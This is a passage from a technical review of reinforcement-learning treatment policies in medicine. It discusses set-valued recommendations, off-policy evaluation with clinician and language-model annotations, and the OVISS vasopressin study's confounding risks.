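A patient can rule out any treatment but can't oblige a doctor to provide one that won't work. Refusing one treatment doesn't mean refusing all care, so the system should still rank the remaining options.

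In a policy with several stages, a patient's refusal has to apply to future decisions as well. Suppose a drug scores 0.75 as the first treatment because surgery is available if it fails, and physiotherapy scores 0.65 with or without surgery to follow. For a patient who has refused surgery, the drug might score only 0.55, which makes physiotherapy the better start. A system that only hides surgery at the later stage will already have begun with the wrong treatment. It should recalculate the Q-values without surgery as soon as the patient refuses, and again if the patient changes their mind.

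## Recommending a set of acceptable treatments

Several treatments usually remain after a system removes those a patient refuses, and most of the methods described so far need preference weights to pick one. A set-valued policy instead returns every treatment that meets some standard, and the patient and clinician choose among them using information that isn't in the record.

Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, give two reasons for recommending a set of treatments. The data may be too thin to show which treatment is best, or the top few may differ too little to matter medically. In their experiment, people who got hints from such a policy did better at a web navigation task than people alone or the computer alone. Finding a web page is very different from choosing a drug, but the result suggests that a person can contribute something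 useful when choosing from a short list.

A third reason has most to do with values. Two treatments may differ a great deal, one better for symptoms and the other for side effects, and patients may disagree about which matters more.

### Keeping what is not clearly worse

*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2018) presents a rule for this third case. Clinicians first specify, for each outcome, how large a difference would justify changing a patient's treatment. With two treatments and two outcomes, the policy recommends one treatment alone if it is better by at least that much on one outcome and not worse by that much on the other. Otherwise, it returns both as options. The method doesn't require anyone to specify how much weight gain a given relief of symptoms is worth.

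They tried the rule on CATIE, a large American trial of schizophrenia drugs, scoring symptoms and body mass index as percentiles and treating a five-point difference as meaningful. For a typical patient among the 295 who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, olanzapine was about 6.5 points better than the alternatives on symptoms and 8 points worse on body mass index. The rule returned both options for every patient. This fairly reflects a real conflict, but a doctor learns nothing about the individual patient from the set alone. The two estimates are more useful, and the screen should show them.

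In a second group, whose first drug hadn't worked, clozapine was about 19 points better on symptoms. The rule recommended only clozapine for most patients and offered a choice to roughly the leanest quarter, whose predicted weight gain was large enough to count. This distinction is shaky because the rule treats estimates from 56 patients as exact, and the estimated link between starting weight and clozapine's effect on weight could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

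The depression trial compared the drug nefazodone alone with the drug plus cognitive behavioural therapy on two outcomes, depression and physical functioning. Among 336 patients, the rule recommended the drug alone to only five, and either the combination or a choice of the two to the rest. It offered the choice mainly to patients with low scores for sleep and for managing their daily roles, because therapy was expected to add little for them. Therapy required up to two clinic visits a week, which neither outcome measures, so a patient who can't get time off work could reasonably take the drug alone.

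A set of two treatments therefore arose for different reasons in the two trials. The depressed patients had a choice because their options differed little, while the patients considering olanzapine had one because each option was much better in some respects and much worse in others. A system should tell the user which situation applies.

Laber and colleagues also simulated what happens when a developer fixes the weights and gets them wrong. When the treatments had opposing, meaningful effects in 45% or 80% of patients, using a slightly wrong weight could be almost as bad as having a clinician always pick the worst option in the set. When only 10% of patients faced such a conflict, fixed weights did well unless they were far off. Sets looked better when conflicts were common partly because Laber and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that clinicians would pick the best option for the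 patient 75% of the time. Where the set rules out few treatments, the result depends almost entirely on that assumption.

### Keeping what is close to the best

The method in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) needs only one outcome, such as survival. It keeps every treatment whose Q-value is within a set percentage of the best. If three treatments have Q-values of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70 and the tolerance is 5%, the cut-off is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so the method keeps only the first two.

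They use a percentage because the loss allowed by a fixed margin could be devastating for a very sick patient. When the best value is 0.20, a 5% tolerance allows a loss of only 0.01, compared with 0.04 in the example.

But a percentage tolerance depends on where the scale puts zero. If the three Q-values are chances of survival, they become 60, 56 and 40 on the AI Clinician's scale, where survival scores 100 and death scores −100. The cut-off is now 57, so the second treatment is excluded too, although nothing about the patient or the drugs has changed. At a 50% chance of survival, the best value is zero and there is no tolerance at all. Below 50%, the best value is negative and the rule stops working. A builder would do better to state the tolerance in terms a clinician can judge, such as percentage points of survival.

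### Why the worst later choice matters

A Q-value estimates how good a treatment is if the clinician chooses the best treatment at every later stage. Under a set-valued policy, the clinician may choose any treatment in the later sets. If each decision allows a 5% loss and the clinician takes the full loss every time, 90% of the original value is left after two decisions, 74% after six, and 40% after 18, which is three days of four-hour steps. A clinician is unlikely to choose that badly every time, but the rule allows it.

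Tang and colleagues therefore give each set the value of its worst member, an idea they take from Milani Fard and Pineau. The calculation has three parts.

1. Find the best achievable value in each state by ordinary Q-learning.
2. Recalculate each treatment's Q-value on the assumption that the clinician will pick the worst option from every later set.
3. Keep the treatment if this lower value is still within 5% of the best achievable one.

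The sets and the values depend on each other, so the program adjusts them together.

Suppose the first two treatments in the example each lead to a later set whose worst option is 4% below its best. Their worst-case values are then 0.80 × 0.96 = 0.768 and 0.78 × 0.96 = 0.749. The cut-off is still 0.76, so the second treatment drops out, and allowing a choice at the later stage leaves only one option at the first.

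In a small navigation problem, the simple rule, which ignores later choices, violated its own limit at low tolerances. At a high tolerance, it kept less than a tenth of the achievable value in the worst case. The worst-case rule stayed within its limit and offered nearly as many options.

Tang and colleagues prove that suitable sets always exist if rewards are never negative and a patient never returns to an earlier state. The proof doesn't cover the clinical experiment they ran next, because patients with sepsis go back and forth between states and death has a negative reward. They suggest adding the time to the description of each state, which would at least prevent a patient from returning to an earlier one.

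### The sepsis experiment

The experiment used data from 20,940 patients and largely followed the AI Clinician's design. On a critical care physician's advice, the researchers changed the cut-offs between fluid levels to 500 mL, one litre and two litres, amounts that doctors would recognise.

With a 5% tolerance, half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment. Tang and colleagues then used two methods to estimate the value of each policy from test patients' records.

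| Policy | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Best single treatment in each state | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Choices spread over the set | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The care patients actually received scored 73.1. According to the paper, the set's value is about 5% to 8% below the best policy's, but from these figures the loss is 8% by one method and 3% by the other. The 8% is a little worrying because the limit on the loss was supposed to hold even for the worst choices from the set, and this estimate doesn't assume those choices.

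The estimates are hard to believe. Ignoring discounting, a rise from 73.1 to 91.6 would mean that better dosing of fluids and vasopressors alone reduces deaths from about 13% to 4%. The experiment is better evidence of what the sets look like than of how many lives either policy would save.

The sets often grouped similar doses together. Tang and colleagues suspect this is reasonable for some patients but not all, because the fluid volumes still differ by a fair amount. In some states, the policy even rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to giving neither. The researchers suggest that these patients were so ill that either choice led to the same result. It may also be impossible to distinguish the two options using the records, since doctors give the highest doses mainly to the sickest patients. If the options really are equivalent, the patient's or family's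 view of intensive treatment should decide between them. But the screen presents a dangerous choice as harmless if the apparent equivalence comes from poor data, so a clinician should review any set whose options differ this much before anyone uses it.

### Several outcomes and changing preferences

*Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) extended the first rule to any number of treatments and stages. In a multi-objective decision process, each treatment has a separate Q-value for every outcome, and the program never adds them up. The basic version drops a treatment only if another is better on every outcome. This keeps the moderate compromises that a weighted sum throws away. It also allows patients to change their minds between stages, because it doesn't assume that the same weights apply to every choice.

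That flexibility takes a lot of computing, because the value of the first drug depends on the treatments that follow. In one arm of the CATIE trial, there were more than 10¹²⁴ ways of choosing from the later sets. Lizotte and Laber considered only the 1,213 that a simple linear model could produce.

Counting only meaningful differences can give inconsistent results with more than two treatments. Take three treatments scored on two outcomes, where a difference of 0.5 matters: X scores 4.9 and 4.9, Y scores 3.0 and 5.2, and Z scores 1.8 and 5.6. X eliminates Y, because Y is much worse on the first outcome and only trivially better on the second. Y eliminates Z for the same reason. But X doesn't eliminate Z, because Z's advantage of 0.7 on the second outcome does matter. A doctor comparing only X and Z would see both, but adding Y would remove Z. Lizotte and Laber avoid this by dropping a treatment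 only if it is meaningfully worse on at least one outcome and has no advantage, however small, on the other. The system can then flag any treatment that offers a trivial gain in exchange for a large loss.

They compared four rules for choosing the first of five drugs in CATIE.

| A drug stays in the set if | Average number of drugs left | States where at least one drug was dropped |
|---|---|---|
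| Some fixed set of weights makes it the best | 2.26 | 100% |
| No other drug beats it on both outcomes | 4.14 | 68% |
| No other drug is meaningfully better, and it has no flag | 4.30 | 55% |
| No other drug is meaningfully better, whatever treatment follows | 2.56 | 100% |

Lizotte and Laber argue that when two rules are equally acceptable, the one that leaves more choice is better. This is hard to accept when a rule keeps 4.30 of five drugs on average, since a doctor could have guessed that most of the drugs in a major trial were reasonable. The last rule seems more useful because it drops about half of the drugs, and those it keeps remain defensible if the patient's priorities change later.

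Another option is to let users set the weights at the time of the decision. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, trained models that take the balance between survival and length of stay as an input, but their evidence is thin. With all the weight on survival, their favoured model scored 0.91 by one scoring method, with a confidence interval 0.62 wide. By the other it scored 0.53, below the 0.57 of a conventional model with fixed weights. They also use length of stay to represent the hospital's resources, so the setting trades a patient's survival against the hospital's costs, and that decision shouldn't be left to whoever is using the software.

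### Families of complete plans

*Near-Equivalent Q-Learning Policies for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Yazzourh and Moodie, 2026) applies the tolerance rule to the kind of Q-learning that statisticians use on trial data and medical records. Applying the rule at every stage would produce too many treatment sequences. Three options at each of six stages already give 729, many of them practically the same.

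They therefore apply the tolerance only once, at the second-to-last stage. For each patient, the program keeps every final-stage treatment value that is close to the best. It then works backwards from the best value, from the second-best, and so on, fitting a separate model each time. This produces a small set of complete plans, each with one recommendation per stage.

They tested this on simulated chemotherapy, choosing a dose each month for six months. They trained on 500 simulated patients, then followed 5,000 others under tolerances of 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%. All the plans kept the sum of tumour size and toxicity lower than any constant dose did, and their results were nearly identical to those of the single best policy.

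Yazzourh and Moodie conclude that many strategies are about equally good in this simulation. They may be right, but it is odd that a 90% tolerance made so little difference. Loosening only one stage may not change the plans much. The simulated patients also had only two characteristics, tumour size and toxicity, and Yazzourh and Moodie acknowledge that real illness would be less smooth.

In a family of plans, each plan's value holds only if the patient stays on it. A patient who takes the second-best option at one visit and switches plans at the next is following a course of treatment that nobody has evaluated. Tang and colleagues' sets don't have this drawback for clinical use.

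### How wide the set should be

Under all of these rules, someone must decide which differences are small enough to ignore, which is the kind of value judgement that sets are meant to avoid. In the sepsis experiment, the best value was above 93 points in three-quarters of the states. A 5% tolerance in those states permits a loss of about 4.7 points, or 2.3 percentage points of survival, which is one extra death in every 43 patients. Few doctors would call two treatments that far apart in survival equivalent without asking what the patient gets in return.

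Yazzourh and Moodie list several ways to set the tolerance. A developer can base it on a clinically important difference, on the typical error in the estimates, or on the share of patients who should get a choice. The last method is the easiest to apply, but it is the hardest to defend because the number of patients who get a choice is unrelated to whether the difference between treatments matters to them.

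Another way to build the set is to use the error in the estimates. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) calculates a plausible range for each treatment's result and keeps every treatment whose upper limit reaches the highest lower limit. If the three treatments in the earlier example had ranges of 0.76–0.84, 0.72–0.84 and 0.62–0.78, all three would stay, because the third treatment's upper limit of 0.78 is above the highest lower limit of 0.76. The third treatment stays because the data can't rule it out, not because it is known to be nearly as good as the best one.

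The size of these sets depends on the statistical method. In a simulation with four treatments, of which one or two were truly best for each patient, the ranges estimated by a linear model left an average of 1.62 treatments in the set, and those estimated by a more flexible model left 2.64. A large set may mean that the treatments are similar, that the records are poor or that the model is cautious, and each calls for a different response from the doctor.

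Sets can still be useful when the measured outcome leaves something out. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues applied another of their methods to 18,538 courses of hormone treatment for in-vitro fertilisation, with six dose levels and the number of egg follicles as the outcome. Most patients had several acceptable doses. A doctor could then choose the lowest to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries, which the follicle count does not measure.

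This works only if the safer option is also close to the best on the measured outcome. Suppose the treatment with a Q-value of 0.70 can be taken at home, while the other two require weeks in hospital. Some patients would accept the lower chance of success, but Tang and colleagues' rule excludes that treatment. Raising the tolerance to 12.5% would include it, along with any equally ineffective treatment that has no such advantage. It is better to measure time in hospital as a second outcome and use Laber and colleagues' rule, which keeps a treatment that is meaningfully better on either outcome. For concerns that nobody has measured, the screen can list the excluded treatments below the set, with their expected results.

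Recommending a set of treatments also doesn't guarantee that the patient chooses. If the doctor picks one of the options before the conversation starts, the patient still hears a single recommendation, which now reflects the doctor's values instead of the developer's.

### What a choice within the set reveals

Each choice from the set can become training data, and it is easier to interpret than an override of a single recommendation because the alternatives are on record. A developer can turn the choices into scores with the formula that Yu, Liu and Zhao fitted to doctors' recorded actions, counting only the options shown.

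If patients often pick the treatment with a Q-value of 0.78 over the one with 0.80, that treatment probably has a benefit that the reward doesn't count. The developer can ask the patients what it is and start measuring it.

The scores apply only to the options shown. With a best value of 0.80 and a 5% tolerance, the most any patient can give up is 0.04. A developer who inferred patients' values from these records would find nobody willing to give up more, and might take this as support for the tolerance, even though the tolerance caused it. We can't tell from the records how many patients would have chosen the treatment at 0.70 if it had been shown.

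Choices also depend on who makes them and how the options are presented. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how clinicians will choose from a set, so they evaluate policies under different assumptions about those choices. Under one, clinicians pick at random. Under another, they keep their old habits, so if they gave one treatment to 60% of similar patients and the other to 20%, they will choose the first 75% of the time. If real choices match the second pattern, they may reflect habit more than anything the patient said.

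The system should store the whole set of acceptable treatments, the order in which they were shown, who made the choice and any reason given. Varying the order between patients will show how often people take the first option because it is first. To learn about treatments outside the set, developers can ask patients to compare written descriptions of treatments, including some from outside it. They can also record each time someone opens the list of excluded treatments and picks one.

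## Estimating how a policy would perform from past records

A hospital needs some idea of how patients would fare under a policy before clinicians start to follow it, whether the policy recommends one treatment or several. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records of care that doctors gave under a different policy, usually their own judgement. The survival figures for Tang and colleagues' sepsis policies came from such methods and were implausibly high.

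### Weighting past patients

Importance weighting gives more weight to past patients whose doctors chose treatments that the new policy would likely have chosen too. Suppose doctors gave treatment X to 80 of 100 similar patients and treatment Y to the other 20, and 48 of the patients on X and 14 of those on Y survived. If a new policy would give everyone Y, each patient on X gets a weight of 0 and each patient on Y gets a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is 14 × 5 / 100, or 70%.

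When there are several decisions, the ratios multiply:

weight = p₁/b₁ × p₂/b₂ × p₃/b₃ × …

where p is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment recorded at that step, and b is the probability that clinicians would. If the policy is twice as likely as clinicians to take each of ten recorded actions, the record counts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times.

Suppose one patient has a weight of 1,024, 999 others have a weight of 1, and 800 of the 999 survived. Weighted importance sampling, the usual version of the method, divides by the total weight, which is 2,023. If the first patient survived, estimated survival is (1,024 + 800) / 2,023, or 90%. If that patient died, the estimate is 40%.

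The effective sample size gives warning of this problem:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The effective sample size here is 2,023² / 1,049,575, or 3.9, so the 1,000 records give about as precise an estimate as four patients treated under the new policy would.

A policy that recommends a single treatment at each step is even harder to evaluate, because a patient's weight falls to 0 if the clinician chooses differently even once. If clinicians choose the recommended dose half the time, one patient in 1,024 will match the policy for ten steps. Over the AI Clinician's 18 steps, it would be one in 262,144, and the hospital that supplied the model's training data had 17,083 admissions. Researchers often deal with this by giving every other treatment a small probability, but then they are evaluating a slightly different policy.

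Researchers also have to estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each recorded action. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used a classifier trained on the same inputs as its sepsis model. Small errors in these estimates multiply across steps. If a classifier puts the probability of each recorded action 10% too low, the weight after ten steps is 2.9 times too large.

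Estimates for rare treatments are especially unreliable. Park and colleagues describe an earlier criticism of Q-learning in sepsis, that common treatments for the sickest patients have reliably poor results, while a rare one may look good because its estimate is noisy. A policy that picks the treatment with the highest estimate will tend to pick the rare one, and the test data will contain few patients who received it. They also mention a proposal to find the moments in the records that affect the estimate most, so that clinicians could read those records and see whether the estimate depends on an unusual patient.

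### Predicting outcomes and correcting the predictions

Fitted Q evaluation does not use weights. Like Q-learning, it works backwards from the last stage, but at each stage it carries back the value of the treatment the policy would choose, not the highest value available. The model will estimate a value for any dose, so its estimate may be unreliable for a dose that almost nobody received.

A doubly robust estimate starts with a model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. For a single decision, it is the average over patients of

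predicted outcome under the policy + weight × (actual outcome − predicted outcome for the treatment given)

In the example above, suppose the model predicts 60% survival on Y. The survival rate of the 20 patients who received Y was 10 points higher, and each has a weight of 5, so the correction is 20 × 5 × 0.10 / 100 = 0.10. This brings the estimate back to 70%. As in APP-RL, only one of the model and the weights needs to be right.

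*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses both methods. Its main policy relies on a critic, a model that scores possible treatments, so the researchers trained separate models for the evaluation. They trained three per policy, from different random starts, and averaged them. They estimated clinicians' probabilities without using test patients' outcomes. They also capped extreme weights and repeated the analysis without the cap, because capping steadies an estimate but pulls it towards the results of ordinary care. In the example with 1,000 patients, capping the largest weight at 20 would raise the effective sample size from 4 to 742 without adding any information about the new policy.

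Both methods in this study use the same policy probabilities, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The researchers restricted these probabilities to treatments that overlapped enough with what clinicians did, so the results apply to the restricted policy. Both methods also fail if doctors acted on facts missing from the records.

*Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. A learning method's apparent performance depended heavily on the evaluation measure and on how the researchers set up the decision problem. In some cases, a random policy did better than the learned ones.

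Choosing the policy with the best estimate adds another error. Suppose a developer trains 500 equally good policies and estimates each one's survival rate with a typical error of two percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best-looking policy will appear about six points better than it is. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) developed a standard procedure for offline learning because earlier work often used methods that could lead to overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. At a minimum, developers need separate groups of patients for training policies, choosing among them and estimating the chosen policy's value.

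### Asking clinicians what would have happened

When few patients received a treatment, clinicians can estimate what it would have done for the others. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) gives a method for combining these estimates, called counterfactual annotations, with real outcomes.

Adding each annotation to the records as an extra patient doesn't work. In a version of their example, half of patients are mildly ill and recover on any drug, and half are severely ill and never recover. The records contain one patient of each kind, both given drug A. A clinician says, correctly, that the mildly ill patient would also have recovered on drug B. If a developer adds this annotation as a third patient, two of the three patients recover, and the estimated recovery rate for a new policy rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because mild illness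 now looks more common than it is.

Tang and Wiens instead keep each patient's total weight at 1 and divide it between the recorded outcome and the annotations. If clinicians annotate every alternative and all the shares are equal, the calculation at each step, starting from the last, is

value = p(a) × (reward + value of the next step) + p(a′) × g(a′) + …

where a is the treatment given, each a′ is an alternative, p is the new policy's probability of choosing it, and g is the clinician's estimate of the total future reward after it. (Discounting is left out.) The clinicians' own probabilities have disappeared from the formula, so the weights can no longer explode.

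If a policy recommends a single treatment at each step, the evaluator follows the patient's record for as long as the doctor did what the policy recommends. Where the doctor first departed from the policy, the evaluator stops and uses the annotation for the recommended treatment. One annotation per patient is therefore enough, whereas annotating every alternative for 1,000 patients, with 25 possible doses and 18 steps, would take 432,000 annotations.

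The procedure also shows how much of the result is opinion. If doctors match the policy half the time at each step, half of the patients' values come from an annotation at the first step, and all but one in 1,024 do after ten steps.

Tang and Wiens tested the method on a sepsis simulator, with 50 datasets of 1,000 simulated patients. The reward ran from −1 to 1.

| Use of annotations | Typical error | Effective sample size | Rank correlation with the policies' true order | Correct verdict on whether a policy beats current care |
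|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 77 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Added as extra patients | 0.128 | 207 | 0.09 | 50.0% |
| Semi-offline method, ideal annotations | 0.013 | 994 | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| Same, but assuming usual care afterwards | 0.070 | 994 | 0.96 | 86.8% |
| Same, with a correction for that assumption | 0.028 | 994 | 0.98 | 90.1% |

The last two rows are the most realistic. An ideal annotation predicts what would happen if the patient received a different dose now and the new policy's doses afterwards. A clinician who has never seen the policy can't predict that, but can estimate what would happen if ordinary care followed the different dose. Tang and Wiens then use a model built from the records to adjust for the difference. With this correction, the share of policies worse than current care that were wrongly judged at least as good fell from 22.0% to 4.2%.

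Random errors in the annotations did little damage because they largely cancel out, but shared errors, such as general optimism about a new drug, don't cancel out. The experiment can't show how common shared errors are, because the annotations were simulated rather than made by clinicians. The effective sample size of 994 is also calculated as if an opinion were as good as an observed outcome. Tang and Wiens recommend the method only for policies that have already passed every check on past records.

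One advantage is that annotators don't have to know what the policy recommends, so they can't simply approve it. If a developer asks for only one annotation per patient, annotators can infer that it is about the recommended dose, so the developer should mix in questions about other doses.

### Where imperfect annotations can safely go

*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when clinicians' estimates are wrong. A doubly robust estimate combines a prediction model with a correction, and clinicians' annotations can be used in either or both.

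In the earlier example of 100 patients, suppose that treatments X and Y went to comparable patients. The true survival rate on Y is 70%, but clinicians estimate that each patient on X would have had a 90% chance of surviving on Y.

| Where the annotations go | Estimated survival if everyone gets Y |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 70% |
| The prediction model only | 70% |
| The correction only | 86% |
| Both | 86% |

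If the annotations go only into the model, it learns from 20 real outcomes averaging 70% and 80 annotations averaging 90%, and predicts 86%. The correction then compares this prediction with the 20 real outcomes and removes the excess. If the annotations also go into the correction, it compares the prediction partly with the clinicians' overestimates. Mandyam and colleagues prove that both versions with annotations in the correction have the same bias, and in their experiments they could do worse than ignoring the annotations. Using annotations only in the model introduces no bias, and a better model can make the estimate more precise.

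Their proof requires that clinicians sometimes gave every treatment the policy might choose, and that the probabilities of their doing so are known. But treatments missing from the records are a main reason for asking clinicians. If nobody had received Y, the model would predict 90% and there would be no real outcomes to correct it. The estimate would then be only as good as the clinicians' judgement, wherever that judgement entered the formula.

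They also ran a test on real records from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Using the records of patients without kidney disease who received potassium through a drip, they estimated how well the more cautious dosing given to kidney patients would work. OpenAI's o1 model supplied the annotations in place of clinicians. With 100 annotations, the version that put them only in the model had the lowest error of all the methods compared, and Tang and Wiens's estimator had the highest. More annotations improved the model-only version at first and then made no difference, while the other two versions remained inaccurate. These results all concern single decisions, so they may not carry over to a course of treatment.

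### Annotations from language models

A language model can supply annotations much more cheaply than clinicians. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MIMIC-IV patients outside intensive care who received potassium or concentrated salt solution. The language model read a summary of the patient and a passage from UpToDate, a medical reference work, then predicted the patient's blood level after a different dose. A formula turned the prediction into a reward, which was 1 for a normal level and fell as the level moved further from normal.

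Five models first predicted potassium and sodium levels after doses that patients had actually received, so the predictions could be checked against the records. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.79 to 0.89 for placing potassium in the right clinical category and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium. This check is useful, and developers can also run it on human annotators, but it doesn't test the most important predictions, which are about doses that doctors avoided for a particular patient.

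The annotations helped most when the policy differed greatly from past care. When the records covered patients on low doses and the policy came from patients on high doses, the best annotations cut the error by 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When the records came from women and the policy from the treatment of men, dosing was nearly the same and there was little error to remove.

The potassium result is less impressive than it looks. Under the published formula, a potassium level of 2.5, one unit below the normal minimum of 3.5, still earns a reward of 0.92, even though it can endanger the heart. Because the reward drops so little, a prediction can be wrong about a serious danger and barely change the estimate. The true value for each comparison also came from different patients, who may have differed in more than their doses.

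More annotations soon stopped helping. The gains levelled off at about 700 for potassium and 500 for sodium, and averaging the predictions of two models did no better than using the best one. Mandyam and colleagues suggest tracking entropy, a measure of how evenly the data cover the possible doses:

H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …)

where q is the share of the data at each dose. With four doses, H can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39, and a developer can stop adding annotations when it gets close. But H would rise just as fast if every annotation were wrong, so it can indicate when to stop but not whether the annotations are any good. APRIL also relies on a prediction model alone, because the researchers had to estimate the clinicians' probabilities and didn't want errors in the weights. It therefore lacks the correction that protected CANDOR's best version.

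The models in these tests are now several generations old, and newer ones may predict laboratory values better. Each reward in APRIL depends on one laboratory result, so APRIL does not test whether any model can predict outcomes such as fatigue or a patient's willingness to continue treatment.

### Estimating patients' own ratings

Some outcomes are patients' own ratings, often given only once, at the end of treatment. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how people would rate a policy they had not experienced.

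In four people with Parkinson's disease, a program adjusted the strength of stimulation from a brain implant every two seconds. Its designed reward penalised both a pattern of brain activity linked to the disease and strong stimulation, which drains the battery. At the end of each session of at least ten minutes, the researchers calculated a human score based half on the patient's satisfaction rating, a quarter on the speed of hand movements and a quarter on tremor.

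The designed reward was a poor guide to the human score. Across the six policies tested on each patient, the linear correlation between the two ranged from −0.28 to −0.60. Gao and colleagues say the sign is negative because the designed reward consists only of penalties, but having only negative scores doesn't make a correlation negative. Unless they entered the penalties as positive numbers, policies that did better on the designed reward tended to get worse human scores. With six policies per patient, this could be chance, but it is a good reason to measure what patients think.

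A single rating after 300 or more steps gives a weighting method little information. Gao and colleagues' program therefore divides the rating into step-by-step rewards that add up to it, and keeps the rewards similar for similar moments. Standard evaluation methods can then use these rewards. Tan and colleagues do something similar with judgements of discharge summaries, and both approaches have the same weakness, because many different divisions add up to the same total.

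The method estimated the human scores and ranked the policies more accurately than simpler approaches, but it was no better at finding the best policy. A second experiment, with 1,288 students using a tutoring program, gave a similar result. Importance weighting raised the rank correlation with the true order of four policies from at most 0.47 to 0.80, but the average loss from choosing the top-ranked policy was 0.41, compared with 0.36 for the simpler approaches. Such a method might help a hospital rule out unpopular policies, but to choose the best one, the hospital should ask patients who have tried the leading candidates.

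### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and may add a second one, vasopressin. The large retrospective study *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) used reinforcement learning to find out when doctors should add vasopressin.

Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the model decides whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combines death in hospital with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. It was trained on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then evaluated on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere.

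In the outside hospitals, doctors started vasopressin in 31% of patients. The rule would have started it in 87%, usually earlier and when the norepinephrine dose was lower. The rule's estimated score, using weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than that of actual care on the study's reward scale (95% interval 15 to 52). In the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the estimated difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). With so many steps, the effective sample size could be small, but the main article doesn't report it.

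In a separate analysis, the adjusted odds of death were 19% lower when the doctor's action matched the rule. The table shows this result and how robust it was.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, outside hospitals | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| With hospital and unit features added, one Pennsylvania hospital group | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
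| Two-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weight on every part of the reward | Not statistically significant |
| False outcome: death in an odd or even hour | 1.17 (0.94–1.44) |
| False treatment: everyone starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins | 1.10 (0.94–1.30) |

The fifth row is the most relevant to the question of values. The benefit was statistically significant with the researchers' weights on death, blood pressure and the rest, but not with equal weights. Equal weights may be a worse choice, but because the finding depends on the researchers' weights, those weights need to be justified.

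The last two rows are falsification tests, which check for effects that should not exist. Neither showed a significant effect, but the first test's estimate, 1.17, is nearly as far from 1 in relative terms as the main result, so the tests are only mildly reassuring.

The largest doubt is about confounding, where something missing from the records affects both treatment and outcome. In an invented example, half of 100 patients are visibly frail, but nobody records it. Frail patients have a 50% chance of survival and the others 90%, whatever the treatment. Doctors give a drug to 40 of the 50 robust patients and 10 of the 50 frail ones. Survival is 82% with the drug and 58% without it, although the drug has no effect. Importance weighting would produce the same error, even with a respectable effective sample size of 50. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*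 (2023) notes that doctors treating sepsis probably used information that a widely used database doesn't contain.

Kalimouttou and colleagues measure their exposure to this problem with an E-value, the strength a hidden factor would need to explain the whole result:

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

where R is the apparent effect as a risk ratio above 1. When deaths are common, 1/√(odds ratio) is a reasonable approximation, so R = 1/√0.81 = 1.11 and E = 1.46. A factor associated with a 1.46-fold difference in both following the rule and dying could explain the finding away. The same calculation for the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a smaller factor could make the result non-significant. (The article describes a factor that raises both adherence and mortality, but that would hide a benefit. A false benefit needs a factor that raises one and lowers the other.)

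A switch to comfort care could easily be that strong. Doctors who have made the switch won't add a second vasopressor, and most of these patients will die. Since the rule recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, many of these deaths would be among patients whose treatment departed from it. The variables described in the article don't include goals of care. Kalimouttou and colleagues do mention unrecorded sources of infection and the possibility that early vasopressin is a sign of closer attention from staff. They rightly conclude that the rule needs randomised trials before use at the bedside, since OVISS makes a good case for a trial but doesn't establish that the rule saves lives.

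### Moving a policy to another setting

An evaluation applies to patients and care like those in the records. Suppose a policy raises survival by four percentage points in severely ill patients and lowers it by two points in the rest. The policy would raise overall survival by one point in an intensive care unit where half the patients are severely ill, but lower it by 0.8 points in an emergency department where a fifth are.

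The inputs can also differ in an emergency department, where patients may have no laboratory results yet and staff may not know when shock began, one of the four most influential inputs in OVISS. In some of the study's hospitals, patients could have developed shock in either setting, but the main article gives no separate results for emergency care.

The number of hospitals can also give a false impression of variety. Of the 10,217 outside patients in OVISS, 61% came from one Pennsylvania group, while 208 hospitals in another database contributed only 9%. The share of patients on a ventilator when shock began was 1% in one dataset and 57% in another. This gap probably reflects differences in recording as well as in care, so a policy that uses ventilation as an input could treat similar patients differently because their hospitals record it differently.

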